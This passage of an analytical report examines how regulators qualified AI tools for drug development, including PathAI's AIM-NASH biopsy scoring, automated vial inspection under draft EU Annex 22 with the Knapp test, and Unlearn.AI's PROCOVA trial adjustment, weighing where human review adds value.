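PathAI also measured how consistent the model was. When it ran the model five times on the same digital images, the scores were identical. When staff rescanned the same glass slides on three separate days, the scores matched 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With scanners and operators at three different sites, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. PathAI had aimed to show agreement significantly above 85%, but across sites it succeeded only for ballooning. The model was still far more consistent than pairs of pathologists, who gave the same score 45% to 70% of the time.

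The model is deterministic, so PathAI's (2025) claim that the algorithm is 100% repeatable holds for a fixed image. But the process of turning tissue into an image introduces variation. Across sites, about one in eight fibrosis comparisons produced a different stage from the same slide.

The larger study tested the full workflow on 1,501 biopsy samples from trials of obeticholic acid, pegbelfermin and semaglutide. Eight pathologists worked without the tool, and at least three of them read each sample. Six pathologists worked with the tool, and each sample received one final assisted score. Some pathologists were in both groups. PathAI also compared the model's unreviewed scores with the reference panel's.

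| Feature | Unaided pathologist | Model alone | Pathologist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

*Agreement with the reference panel, as weighted kappa.*

AI-assisted pathologists did better than unaided ones on inflammation and ballooning, the two features with the most disagreement. EMA noted that there was almost no difference on steatosis and fibrosis.

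### What the pathologist's approval changed

The last two columns of the table are nearly identical. Adding a pathologist to the model raised the kappa by 0.017 for fibrosis and by 0.003 or less for the other features. The two columns cover slightly different sets of slides, and their confidence intervals overlap, so even the gain for fibrosis may be due to chance.

The rejection rule probably explains much of this. Pathologists disagreed with the model by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and the model's score stood. They disagreed by two points, enough to override the model, in only 0.27% of cases for steatosis and 1.83% for fibrosis.

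It's hard to say whether a looser rule would have been better. Unaided pathologists matched the reference panel no better than the model on fibrosis and clearly worse on ballooning, so letting them change scores freely might have added as many errors as it removed. But a pathologist who has seen the model's score and still disagrees may have a good reason. PathAI could test this with data it already has by checking whether the reference panel agreed with the model or the pathologist when their scores differed by one point. EMA's opinion doesn't include such an analysis.

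Assisted pathologists also agreed closely with each other. On 79 slides that several of them reviewed, kappas between pairs ranged from 0.91 to 1 across the four features. The one-point rule inflates this agreement, because two pathologists who privately disagree can both sign off on the model's score and be recorded as agreeing perfectly.

The pathologist may contribute more by deciding which slides to score. The model returned no score for seven slides because the images were blurry, while pathologists using it left up to 4% of slides unscored. Kappa does not measure the benefit of excluding a bad slide. But judging by the sample counts, assisted pathologists gave no fibrosis stage to about 23 slides that both the model and the reference panel had staged, so experts also seem to differ about which slides are usable.

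EMA relied on the pathologist's presence to cover several gaps in the evidence. PathAI acknowledged that it had not trained the model on some kinds of artefact, stain variation and fragmented tissue. EMA judged these gaps to be of fairly low relevance because a qualified pathologist would always take part. The coloured overlays missed their accuracy target for ballooning, and EMA wrote that the overlay study had formally not succeeded. It accepted the result anyway, partly because the overlays only supplement the pathologist's own reading. Relying on the pathologist is reasonable for problems a pathologist can easily see, such as a torn sample. It's less convincing for subtle scoring errors, because there is little sign in the larger study that reviewers corrected many of them.

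### EMA's questions and limits

EMA sent PathAI two rounds of written questions, the first after a meeting in September 2023. In some of them, EMA asked for the rates at which the tool wrongly included or excluded patients, because a kappa measures the amount of disagreement but not its direction.

The answers showed that, for fibrosis, the tool was 9.3 percentage points better than unaided pathologists at recognising patients whom the reference panel placed at stage 2 or 3, but 8.6 points worse at excluding those whom the panel placed at other stages. A trial using the tool would therefore mistakenly admit more patients as stage 2 or 3. EMA did not determine whether this pattern was systematic or due to chance.

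EMA was also concerned that the data included few samples of mild disease. Only 0.9% of the samples in the larger study had no fibrosis, and only 0.8% had no lobular inflammation. PathAI replied that trials mostly enrol sicker patients. This is true at the start of a trial, but an effective drug moves patients towards the low scores, where PathAI had the least data. When PathAI tested how well the tool separates fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the rest, the confidence interval extended beyond the 0.1 margin.

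In a trial, one pathologist with the tool would replace a panel of three, so individual pathologists may not be the right comparison. PathAI therefore compared assisted scores with the combined scores of a second panel. The assisted scores agreed with the reference panel slightly less well than the second panel's did, but the gap stayed within the 0.1 margin for every feature. PathAI's announcement describes the tool as "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists", which is a little stronger than this exploratory analysis supports.

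EMA concluded that scores from the tool were at least about as consistent as manual scores, and more so for some features. It recommended qualification with several limits:

- A single central pathologist uses the tool as an aid, for enrolment and for endpoints in phase 2 and phase 3 trials.
- The slides must come from the Aperio AT2 scanner.
- The opinion covers only the locked version of the model. Companies must document every later change in their applications for approval, and a major change may require a new qualification.
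- The opinion does not extend to the final endpoint of progression to cirrhosis.

EMA also advised drug developers to check whether the apparent drug effect changes when they use the model's scores for rejected slides instead of the human ones. This check is sensible but probably weak, because it would change so few scores. In a trial with 900 patients and two biopsies each, about 33 of the 1,800 fibrosis scores would come from human readers at the rejection rate in the larger study.

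### FDA's terms

On 8 December, FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified its first AI drug development tool, AIM-NASH. PathAI first met the agency about the tool in January 2020, according to PathAI's reply to EMA's questions. Reuters' *US FDA qualifies first AI tool* (2025) reports that any drug development programme can now use it within the qualified context of use. PathAI says that companies can rely on the tool in applications without FDA reviewing it again, and that it allows a single pathologist to score the biopsies.

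FDA requires pathologists to remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. They must review the slide image and the model's output before accepting or rejecting the scores. The announcement gives no threshold for how large a disagreement justifies rejection. If the one-point rule also applies in the US, pathologists will be fully responsible for some scores that they think are wrong but cannot change.

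FDA based its decision on studies in which pathologists using the AI tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. PathAI makes a stronger claim, emphasizing superiority on ballooning and inflammation. FDA's comparison is also with individual pathologists, although the agency notes that several experts currently assess each biopsy.

In August, FDA (2025) accepted a proposal to start qualifying a non-invasive measurement of liver stiffness as an endpoint in MASH trials for patients without cirrhosis. If the measurement is qualified, some trials may not need a biopsy score to judge whether the drug worked.

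### One reader in place of three

The arrangement adds a pathologist's check to the model's score, but it removes two other checks because the pathologist's colleagues no longer read the same slide independently.

Even if automation bias makes the review nominal, average accuracy probably suffers less than one might expect. A pathologist who accepted every score would produce the model's own results, which were about as good as an unaided pathologist's on steatosis and fibrosis and better on the other two features. A careless pathologist working without the tool could do much worse.

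The more important loss is independence. Three pathologists make somewhat different mistakes, and a majority vote removes many of them, but a model makes the same kind of mistake on every slide with the same appearance, in every trial that uses it. The pathologist sees the model's score while reviewing, so the two readings aren't independent. Even if they were, the one-point rule would discard most of the pathologist's independent judgement.

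A sponsor could preserve more of the pathologist's independent judgment by having the pathologist record a score before seeing the model's. A second pathologist could then review any one-point difference that would change whether the patient counts as a responder. This would give up some of the time saved by using AI, but less than a full panel would. It would also produce a record of how often the pathologist's initial score matches the model's.

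### When blinding protects the comparison

Most large drug trials randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo and don't tell the people assessing the results who received which. If one model scores every biopsy, any flaw in it affects the scores of both groups. Whether the flaw distorts the trial's result depends on whether the model's error rates are the same in both groups.

Suppose that p is the true share of responders in a group. The scoring method correctly identifies a share Se of the true responders (its sensitivity) and a share Sp of the non-responders (its specificity). The response rate that the trial reports is then

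p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

If Se and Sp are the same in both groups, the reported difference between them is

(Se + Sp − 1) × (true difference)

Suppose the true response rate is 30% on a drug and 15% on placebo, and the scoring method has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The trial would report rates of 31% and 20.5%, which shrinks the difference from 15 points to 10.5. The sponsor would need roughly twice as many patients to detect the smaller difference. If the drug had no effect, both groups would have the same expected response rate however bad the scoring was, so errors of this kind don't bias the trial towards a false benefit.

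That is reassuring to a regulator worried about approving useless drugs, except in trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Poor scoring makes any two drugs look more alike, so in these trials it can help a weaker drug pass.

Blinding doesn't solve the problem when the drug itself changes the error rates. Suppose a drug clears fat from the liver without reducing scarring, and a model tends to assign too high a fibrosis stage to fatty tissue. The model would assign a lower stage after treatment because there is less fat, and the trial would record an improvement in fibrosis. If 15% of patients in each group truly improved, the model correctly counted 80% of them, and it wrongly counted 10% of non-responders as responders on placebo but 20% on the drug, the trial would report response rates of 20.5% on placebo and 29% on the drug. The drug would seem to reduce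 scarring in an extra 8.5% of patients even though it had no effect on scarring.

Nobody has shown that AIM-NASH makes this error, and human readers could make it too. But at least two of the three readers on a panel would have to make it for the panel's score to be wrong, whereas AIM-NASH would repeat it on every affected slide. The pathologist could not correct it if the score was off by one stage.

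PathAI reduced the risk by training on biopsies from trials of three classes of MASH drug and adding several more classes in later tests. A drug with a new mechanism could still alter the tissue in ways that none of those biopsies showed.

EMA looked for signs of bias in five completed trials that PathAI or its partners had rescored with the model alone:

- For pegbelfermin, only the model's scores showed a statistically significant effect, although the manual scores pointed the same way.
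- In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, the model found that 41% of patients on the drug and 19% on placebo improved by at least two points on the activity score. The central pathologist had found 56% and 26%. Both differences were significant.
- In a semaglutide trial in patients without cirrhosis, the model's scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response, but smaller effects at the lower doses.
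- In a semaglutide trial in patients with cirrhosis, response rates for fat, inflammation and ballooning fell in both groups, and the conclusions stayed the same.
- In the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, response rates were somewhat lower in all groups, and the drug still worked.

Because the changes went in both directions, EMA saw no reason to suspect systematic bias. This is decent evidence that the model doesn't generally overstate drugs' effects. It's weaker evidence against errors specific to one drug, since a model that overstated one drug's effect and understated another's would also produce changes in both directions.

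A more recent trial, WAYFIND, tested semaglutide combined with cilofexor and firsocostat in patients with cirrhosis due to MASH. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the combination missed its primary fibrosis endpoint with manual scoring but met it with the tool. PathAI concludes that the trial would have succeeded if the investigators had planned to use the tool from the start.

PathAI may be right, since less noisy scoring should reveal real effects that manual scoring misses. But the same result could occur if the drugs changed the tissue in a way that the model misread, and comparing the two sets of scores can't show which explanation is correct. PathAI also has a commercial interest in the first explanation. Better evidence would come from following the patients to see whether those with improved scores had fewer liver complications.

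Sponsors could test for drug-related errors without waiting for long-term outcomes. A panel that sees neither the model's scores nor the treatment assignments could reread biopsies from a random sample of patients, and the sponsor could compare the model's error rates in the two treatment groups. Suppose the panel judged that 200 patients in each group had not improved. If the model wrongly counted 10% of them as responders in one group and 20% in the other, the difference would be statistically significant about 80% of the time. PathAI's monitoring plan already includes comparing some cases with a consensus panel. EMA's description of the plan mentions comparisons at different time points and score levels, but not between treatment groups.

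## The view that a tested model may decide alone on the production line

Modern filling lines inspect vials without a person approving each one, whereas a pathologist approves every AIM-NASH score. Cameras photograph the vial, software compares the images with preset limits, and the machine ejects the vial or lets it pass. Control Design's *How to meet pharmaceutical manufacturing standards with automated inspection* reports that operators set up the program for each batch and oversee the run, while software makes every accept or reject decision.

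People who think a tested model may decide alone point out that factories have let machines accept and reject product for decades. In their view, a company only has to show that the new machine does the job at least as well as whatever did it before. Veillon, Shabushnig and colleagues (2023) extend this reasoning to trained models in *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products*. They argue that a company can freeze the model and then qualify it in the same way as existing inspection machines. Several of them work for medicine makers such as GSK and Amgen, and others for firms that sell inspection technology.

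EU rules for sterile medicines already take this form. Annex 1 of the GMP guide, quoted in PDA Letter, tells manufacturers to validate automated inspection for known defects and to make sure it performs at least as well as manual inspection.

### How a machine inspects a vial

Manufacturers must inspect every container of an injectable medicine after filling. *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (Gassenbauer, 2025) describes the standard manual method, in which an inspector looks at each unit for five seconds against a black background and five seconds against a white one. At that pace, one person would need almost 28 hours to inspect 10,000 vials of the imaginary liver medicine, while a machine that inspects 300 a minute would need 33 minutes. About half of the 172 sites in a 2023 industry survey still inspected by hand for particles and container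 faults.

The machine spins each vial so that any particles in the liquid start to move. It then takes a series of images and looks for objects that move against the fixed background of the glass. In a conventional machine, an engineer has written the rules for what counts as a defect, such as a dark moving spot above a certain size. The only difference in a machine with a trained model is that a neural network learns from labelled images which vials to reject.

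Rule-based machines often reject good vials because an air bubble can look like a particle. If the engineer makes the rules more sensitive, the machine catches more real defects but also rejects more good vials with bubbles. *Automated Visual Inspection* also attributes high reject rates to machines' ability to see much smaller particles than people can. When human inspection is the standard, some "false" rejects may therefore be vials in which the machine correctly found a particle that the inspector missed.

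Many factories add a second stage for doubtful vials, often a longer manual inspection. Quality staff also commonly inspect a random sample of the accepted vials against preset limits. Gassenbauer notes that they usually do this by eye, because people are better at noticing new or unexpected defects.

Annex 1 also requires manufacturers to test the machine with representative defects before each run and at regular intervals throughout the batch. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* interprets this as a short functional test before the batch and another after it, with extra tests after a repair, restart or alarm. This is a fairly loose reading of "throughout", because the final test will detect a camera that fails halfway through and stays broken but may miss one that fails for ten minutes and recovers.

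### The Knapp test

To show that a machine detects defects as well as human inspectors do, a company first has to measure how well the inspectors detect them. The usual method goes back to Knapp and Kushner's *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures* (1980). It treats detection as a probability, since the same inspector may reject a vial one day and pass it the next.

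A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how a LEO Pharma factory in Vernouillet carried out the test:

1. Staff assembled a test kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle and 90% were good. The particles included glass, steel, rubber, plastic and fibres in several sizes.
2. Five qualified inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results per unit. The share of rejections is the unit's probability of detection.
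3. Staff sorted the units into three zones: an accept zone below 30%, a grey zone from 30% to 70%, and a reject zone from 70% upwards.
4. They averaged the detection rates of the units in the reject zone. This average, the reject zone efficiency, is the standard that the machine has to meet.
5. The machine inspected the same units 50 times. Its average for the units in the human reject zone had to be at least as high.

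The following example uses six invented vials and invented results:

| Vial | Fault | People | Machine | Counts towards the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large glass fragment | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| B | Steel particle | 96% | 100% | Yes |
| C | Rubber fragment | 86% | 96% | Yes |
| D | Textile fibre | 72% | 60% | Yes |
| E | Small glass fragment | 50% | 90% | No |
| F | Tiny plastic particle | 10% | 40% | No |

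People's reject zone efficiency is (100 + 96 + 86 + 72) / 4 = 88.5%. The machine's is (100 + 100 + 96 + 60) / 4 = 89%, so it passes. But it is worse than people at finding the fibre, which can't be seen from the average. The average also excludes vials E and F, where the machine did much better, because people didn't detect them reliably enough for them to count.

A machine can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. LEO Pharma's product contained harmless bubbles, so staff looked at the saved images to check that the machine had rejected each defective unit because of its particle. The first tests produced around 4,000 image sequences to check. To reduce the work, the factory turned to published tables that give the minimum number of runs for a statistically sound comparison:

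runs = N / number of units in the reject zone

N is a constant that depends on how well the people and the machine perform. If both detect 88%, N is 914. A kit with 80 units in the reject zone then needs 12 runs, and a kit with 30 such units needs 31 runs.

### Published detection rates

People miss many small particles. Gassenbauer cites a detection rate of about 4% for a 50-micrometre particle in a 10 mL vial of clear liquid under the standard manual method. Someone with good eyesight can make out a gap of that size on a printed chart 18 cm away, but a particle drifting in liquid behind curved glass is much harder to see.

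Some machines have very high reported detection rates, though the tests often favoured them. In *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination*, skilled workers picked out 112 bottles of glucose solution with typical particles, and the machine detected all but one (about 99.1%). The test therefore left out bottles whose particles the workers couldn't see.

*High Precision Medicine Bottles Vision Online Inspection System and Classification* (2021) reports that a machine with a trained classifier inspected 413,763 bottles, missing three defective ones and rejecting 298 good ones. The published error rates imply that about 5,300 bottles were defective, so the machine missed roughly one defective bottle in 1,800. The comparison with human inspection is weak because one worker inspected 46,081 bottles in eight hours, or about 0.6 seconds per bottle.

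*Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest result against machines, from a hospital pharmacy in Lyon. Three trained operators and one automated machine inspected 16 vials, ten of which contained glass, stopper fragments or fibres. The machine compared successive images to find moving objects. The operators found every defect, while the machine missed 23% of defects in the 50 mL vials and 95% in the 10 mL vials, and rejected many good vials.

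The study is small, and the operators had trained on the set of vials from which the 16 came, so their perfect score probably overstates how well they would do on unfamiliar vials. The machine's results are still bad. Jambon and colleagues suggest that the machine sometimes failed to stir up the particles, especially in larger vials, but it did far worse on the smaller ones. Supporters of machine inspection could fairly point out that this machine would have failed a Knapp test on the 10 mL vials. The difference between the two sizes also shows that a good result with one container is weak evidence of how a machine will do with another.

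Veillon and colleagues report that deep learning improves detection and reduces false rejects compared with conventional tools. Gassenbauer's literature review is more mixed. In one 2019 study of freeze-dried medicines, a neural network classified 85–90% of the validation images correctly. If that rate held on a production line, the network would misclassify at least 1,000 of every 10,000 vials, although validation images probably include more difficult cases than a normal batch. However, a thesis on similar products estimated that deep learning could cut the share of vials needing manual inspection from 30% to about 6%.

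*The Automated Inspection of Opaque Liquid Vaccines* (2020) describes deep learning as almost matching people. But the researchers used human judgement as the correct answer, so people scored 100% by definition and the model could not have beaten them. No public study seems to compare people, a rule-based machine and a deep-learning model on the same vials, and this paper's figures can't show which is best.

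### Release on process data

In real-time release testing, a manufacturer replaces some laboratory tests on the finished product with measurements taken during production. For example, to check whether tablets contain consistent amounts of the drug, a laboratory traditionally tests 10 tablets from a batch that may contain a million, and 20 more if the first result is unclear.

To replace that test, chemists shine near-infrared light on samples whose drug content they know. They fit a statistical model that converts the reflected light into an estimate of drug content, and check it against laboratory results for new samples. If the regulator authorises the method for that product, a sensor on the line measures the powder or tablets during production, and software compares the estimates with the limits. The Qualified Person then certifies the batch using these results instead of the laboratory's.

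Annex 17 of the EU GMP guide sets the conditions for releasing a batch based on real-time results. One condition is that if those results fail, the manufacturer can't use a laboratory test of the finished product to release the batch instead. This prevents companies from choosing whichever result they prefer.

The oldest example of this approach is parametric release, which FDA has accepted for some injectable medicines since the 1980s. The manufacturer sterilises the sealed containers with steam and releases the batch based on records of time, temperature and pressure, without testing samples for microbes. These records are better evidence than the test they replace, because a small sample would probably miss a rare contaminated container.

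A steam steriliser is a limited precedent for a neural network because its physics is well understood. The near-infrared model is a closer precedent because chemists fit it to data and it can fail on material unlike the samples they used. The definition of a model in draft Annex 22, read literally, might even cover the near-infrared model.

### Automatic diversion

In continuous manufacturing, ingredients enter one end of the line while finished tablets leave the other. In 2015 the FDA approved Orkambi, a cystic fibrosis medicine made this way, and in 2016 it allowed Janssen to switch the HIV medicine Prezista from batch to continuous production. If a feeder briefly delivers too much of the drug, the manufacturer can divert the affected material and keep the rest. Under ICH's Q13 guideline on continuous manufacturing, companies should know how material moves through the line and set criteria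 for diversion in advance.

The system has to calculate when the bad material will arrive at the point where it can be diverted. Suppose, for illustration, that powder spends an average of τ = 2 minutes in a blender that mixes it perfectly. If the feeder starts delivering 20% too much drug, the excess in the powder leaving the blender after t minutes is

20% × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

If the fault lasts one minute, the excess peaks at about 7.9% and then declines. With a limit of 5%, the powder exceeds it from about 35 to 114 seconds after the fault begins. On a line making 2,000 tablets a minute, that is about 2,700 tablets. A cautious manufacturer would also divert tablets made just before and after that period, in case the blender does not mix perfectly.

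An operator who had to approve the diversion would have about half a minute to notice the alarm, work out which material was affected and respond. An unnecessary diversion wastes some tablets, but a late one could put bad tablets into the batch, so it makes sense to let the system act first and have people investigate afterwards. The argument is weaker for material that the system accepts, because if a sensor misses a fault, the tablets continue down the line.

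### Batch records reviewed by exception

An electronic batch record can contain thousands of entries, such as weights, temperatures, times and signatures. In a conventional review, quality staff check all of them. With review by exception, they see only the entries that break a preset rule, such as a mixing step that ran too long or a missing signature.

In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the MHRA describes exception reports as validated searches for predefined abnormal data or actions that need further attention. Validation matters because the reviewer no longer sees the other entries. If someone typed the wrong temperature limit into the software, every batch record will look clean until someone discovers the mistake.

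Because US law requires the quality unit to review all production and control records, it's unclear how far companies can limit human review to what software flags. A company can argue that the unit reviews the whole record by approving the rules, checking that the software applies them correctly and examining whatever it flags. This argument is convincing for a temperature limit, which anyone can look up and test. It would be less convincing if a trained model decided what to flag, because nobody could read its rules in the same way.

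### What a trained model would have to prove

Draft Annex 22 would apply the same approach to AI in critical GMP applications, but only to static, deterministic models. The text is also available as *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates that helped draft it. The draft mentions reviewing every output only for models that inform a human decision and that the company has tested less thoroughly.

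The central requirement, clause 4.3 ("No decrease"), is that a company may not set the pass mark for a model below what the existing process already achieves. The maker of the liver medicine would therefore first have to measure how well its present inspectors or machines detect defects. An expert in the process would then define the criteria, and the company would approve them before testing. The criteria can differ between subgroups, such as types of defect. The machine in the invented Knapp test would have failed if there had been a separate criterion for fibres.

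Section 5 says that test data should cover all common and rare variations in the intended use, with enough examples in each subgroup for reliable statistics. The company should verify the labels very carefully, for example by having several experts check them independently. The section also advises against using generative AI to produce test data.

Companies often make their own samples of rare defects because real ones are hard to collect, but a neural network trained on them may learn the wrong feature. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* gives the example of plaster used to imitate a freeze-dried medicine. The plaster is matt, while the real product has reflective crystals. If the defective samples are plaster, a network might do well in the test by recognising plaster instead of the defect. A rule-based machine that measures only size and contrast is less likely to make this mistake.

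Section 6 is meant to keep the test independent of the training. If a company sets aside test data from a larger pool, it must do so before training starts, and the developers must never have had access to them. The company should log access, keep no other copies, and record each time it uses the data for a test. Recording each use matters because a team that keeps adjusting a model and retesting it on the same images will gradually fit the model to those images. Physical objects used in the test, such as vials, must not have been part of the training or development data, even in different photographs, unless the features are independent.

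Under section 8, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision, and people should review those features before approving the results. For the vial camera, a heat map could show whether the network rejected a vial because of the particle or a reflection on the glass. LEO Pharma's staff checked for the same problem by looking through saved images.

Under clause 9.2, if the model's confidence is very low, the company should consider having it report "undecided" instead of accepting or rejecting the vial. Suppose that it does so for 2% of the 10,000 vials. A person would need about 33 minutes to inspect those 200 at ten seconds each, compared with almost 28 hours for the whole batch. This helps only with errors that the model makes at low confidence.

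Once the model is in use, clause 10.3 requires the company to monitor its performance regularly, in case the lighting deteriorates, for example. Clause 10.4 requires it to check whether the incoming data still resemble the data it tested the model on. Changes to physical objects also need an assessment. If the maker of the liver medicine changed the vial, it would have to decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. Given the results from Lyon, retesting would be wise if the new vial were a different size.

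A model's input is easier to monitor than the defects it misses. A company can measure the brightness of every image, but it learns about a missed defect only if a later check or a complaint reveals it. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* calls qualification a snapshot and says continuous oversight is more important. *Requalification of an Automatic Inspection System (AVI)* recommends requalifying inspection machines every year if possible, and at least every two years, with an analysis of trends in routine performance.

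These clauses may still change before the annex is final. According to the software vendor Scilife, EMA's inspectors working group aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026.

### The decisions that stay with people

Even when a model accepts or rejects each vial by itself, people define its intended use, choose the acceptance criteria, approve the test plan and judge whether the results are good enough. If a supplier built and tested the model, the manufacturer still has to review the documentation.

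During production, people handle the vials the model leaves undecided, inspect a sample of the accepted vials and investigate unusual reject rates. The quality unit or the Qualified Person then decides whether to release the batch. The draft doesn't specify who should handle undecided vials, but the manual second stage that many factories already use would be an obvious choice.

Letting a tested model decide alone makes a few early decisions more important. If an expert leaves a type of defect out of the test data, the model may miss it in every batch until someone notices, much as AIM-NASH would repeat an error on every similar slide. The sample inspection is valuable partly because inspectors may recognise a defect that nobody thought to include.

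### When the human baseline is poor or unknown

Requiring a machine to be no worse than people sets a low standard for defects that people often miss. In a Knapp test, the machine has to match people only on defects that they detect at least 70% of the time. If people find a 50-micrometre particle in 4% of inspections, the particle falls in the accept zone, and a machine that never finds it can still pass.

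Supporters reasonably answer that if a factory rejects a machine that outperforms its inspectors because the machine falls short of some ideal, patients get medicine that has been checked less well. Comparing the machine with the existing process is the right way to decide whether to replace that process. But the comparison doesn't show that either is good enough, so a company also needs a fixed minimum. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* supports something close to this, suggesting that companies that qualify their inspectors against fixed criteria should apply similar criteria to machines.

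The wording of draft Annex 22 could also raise the standard over time. Annex 1 compares automated inspection with manual inspection, however good the factory's current machine is, while clause 4.3 of the draft refers to the process that the model replaces. If a company replaces a rule-based machine that already outperforms people, the new model would have to match the machine. The draft lists measures of both missed defects and wrongly rejected vials, but it doesn't say whether finding more defects can make up for rejecting more good vials.

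The measured baseline may also be better than everyday human performance. Inspectors in a Knapp test know they are being tested, and a tenth of the units in LEO Pharma's kit were defective, far more than in a normal batch, so they may well look harder or reject more readily than they would late in an ordinary shift. For missed defects, this makes the comparison more cautious because the machine has to meet a higher standard.

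A harder problem arises when a company hasn't measured how well its staff do the work. For v inspection of vials, a company can assemble a kit and measure its inspectors' performance in a few weeks. For other work, such as deciding why a batch went outside its limits, there may be no agreed set of correct answers, and experienced staff may disagree about the cause. A company that doesn't know how often its investigators get the cause wrong can't show that a model would do at least as well.

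## The view that rules fixed in advance can replace later judgment in trial design and dosing

The case for letting a model make decisions on a filling line depends on how well it performs compared with people. In clinical trials, there is another argument for limiting human judgment, which applies even to excellent experts. Someone who can change an analysis after seeing the results may steer it towards the answer they hope for, often without noticing. On this view, experts should write their decisions down as rules before the data arrive and not change them afterwards.

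Sponsors usually design a trial so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If a statistician could choose between five reasonable analyses after seeing the data, and the five results were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Sponsors therefore commit to a statistical analysis plan before anyone analysing the trial learns who received the drug. An AI model adds many more choices to settle beforehand, such as which past patients to train it on and when to stop training.

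### A prediction for every participant

PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, is a method for making trials more precise with predictions about each participant. It comes from Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company. Sponsors may use it for the main analysis of phase 2 and phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a blood level or a test score, according to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). It has three steps:

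1. Developers train a model on past patients who received a placebo or standard care. From facts known before treatment, the model predicts how each trial participant would do without the new drug. This prediction is the participant's prognostic score.
2. Statisticians estimate how closely the scores track real outcomes, and use that estimate to decide how many people the trial needs.
3. After the trial, they estimate the drug's effect with a linear regression that includes the score as a covariate, meaning a characteristic that the analysis adjusts for.

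With one covariate, the regression estimates the effect as

(average outcome on drug − average outcome on placebo) − b × (average score on drug − average score on placebo)

where b is the slope that relates scores to outcomes. If the drug group happens to contain more people with a poor outlook, the second term corrects for it.

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues show in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) that adjusting for the score multiplies the variance of the estimated effect, and so the number of participants needed, by about 1 − ρ². The formula assumes a large trial with equal groups, and the same variance and correlation in both. Suppose a trial of the liver medicine measures liver fat and would need 400 participants without adjustment. If ρ is 0.5, adjustment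 reduces that number to 400 × (1 − 0.25) = 300.

That example is optimistic. Schuler and colleagues, who worked at Unlearn.AI, cite "folk wisdom" among biostatisticians that a good model explains 10% to 30% of the variance, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.32 to 0.55. In their Alzheimer's data, ρ was 0.44, while a single baseline measurement, part of a cognitive test, had a correlation of 0.39. In a 400-person trial, the model would reduce the number of participants needed by about 77 and the single measurement by about 61, so machine learning would account for only about 16 of the reduction. For this reason, EMA expects sponsors to justify using PROCOVA over ordinary adjustment. The extra benefit comes mainly from relationships that a straight line fits badly.

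Schuler and colleagues also reanalysed an Alzheimer's trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people. They trained a model on 6,919 past patients and added its scores to the analysis. This narrowed the confidence interval for the main outcome, but DHA still showed no significant benefit. The reanalysis is a reasonable demonstration of the method, though EMA objected that the version submitted to it left out people who had dropped out, which would be unacceptable in a real application.

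The opinion does not cover yes-or-no outcomes, such as the responder endpoints in MASH trials, or survival times. The AI company Owkin has announced an EMA letter of support for adjusting survival analyses with deep-learning predictions in trials for mesothelioma and liver cancer. Such a letter encourages further work and carries less weight than a qualification.

### What a bad prediction costs

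Suppose the model predicts three percentage points too much liver fat for every participant. The error is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the difference between them. Erratic errors don't favour either group on average, because the scores use only information from before treatment and random assignment gives both groups the same expected score. The second term of the formula therefore averages zero over many trials, however poor the predictions are.

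EMA agreed, with some statistical conditions, that neither the false-positive rate nor the absence of bias depends on how well the model predicts. The proof assumes a large trial, so EMA recommends a slightly more cautious test for small ones. False positives can also increase if the groups differ in size and the score predicts better on placebo than on the drug, but a standard correction deals with this.

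A poor model lowers the trial's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. Suppose the sponsor of the liver medicine enrols 300 people, expecting a ρ of 0.5 and a power of 80%. Power falls to about 72% if ρ turns out to be 0.3, and to about 68% if the predictions are worthless. The chance that a useless drug produces a significant result stays at 5%, but patients may lose a drug that works.

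Models often perform better on the data used to build them than on new patients. In its handbook, Unlearn.AI therefore tells statisticians to multiply the estimated correlation by a deflation factor. The factor can be close to 1 after extensive testing on outside data, but might be 0.5 if the developers built and tested the model on the same data. In the 400-person example, a factor of 0.9 cuts the trial to 319 people, and a factor of 0.5 cuts it to 375. Choosing the factor takes judgment, but the statistician has to do it before the trial starts. EMA noted that Unlearn.AI had used 0.9 in its own Alzheimer's example without a clear rationale, and wants sponsors to test other assumptions too.

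A prognostic score fixed in advance may not suit the patients in a new trial. Ordinary adjustment estimates the weight of each characteristic from the trial's own data, but the weights inside the score are set beforehand. If the trial enrols a different kind of patient, a simple linear adjustment may work better than a complex score with outdated weights. EMA did not qualify any procedure for building the model, partly because it could not foresee whether prediction would succeed in every disease. For instance, a model built on past patients can predict poorly once a new standard treatment is introduced.

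Doctors also learn less about safety from a smaller trial. If 200 of 400 participants take the liver medicine, the chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 100 is about 87%. If 150 of 300 take it, the chance falls to about 78%. A better prediction of liver fat doesn't make up for that, and EMA accepts a smaller trial only if it is still large enough for the trial's other purposes.

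### Predicted patients in place of real ones

A sponsor could go further and use predictions instead of a placebo group. Everyone in the trial would take the drug, and the estimated effect would be

average outcome on drug − average predicted outcome without it

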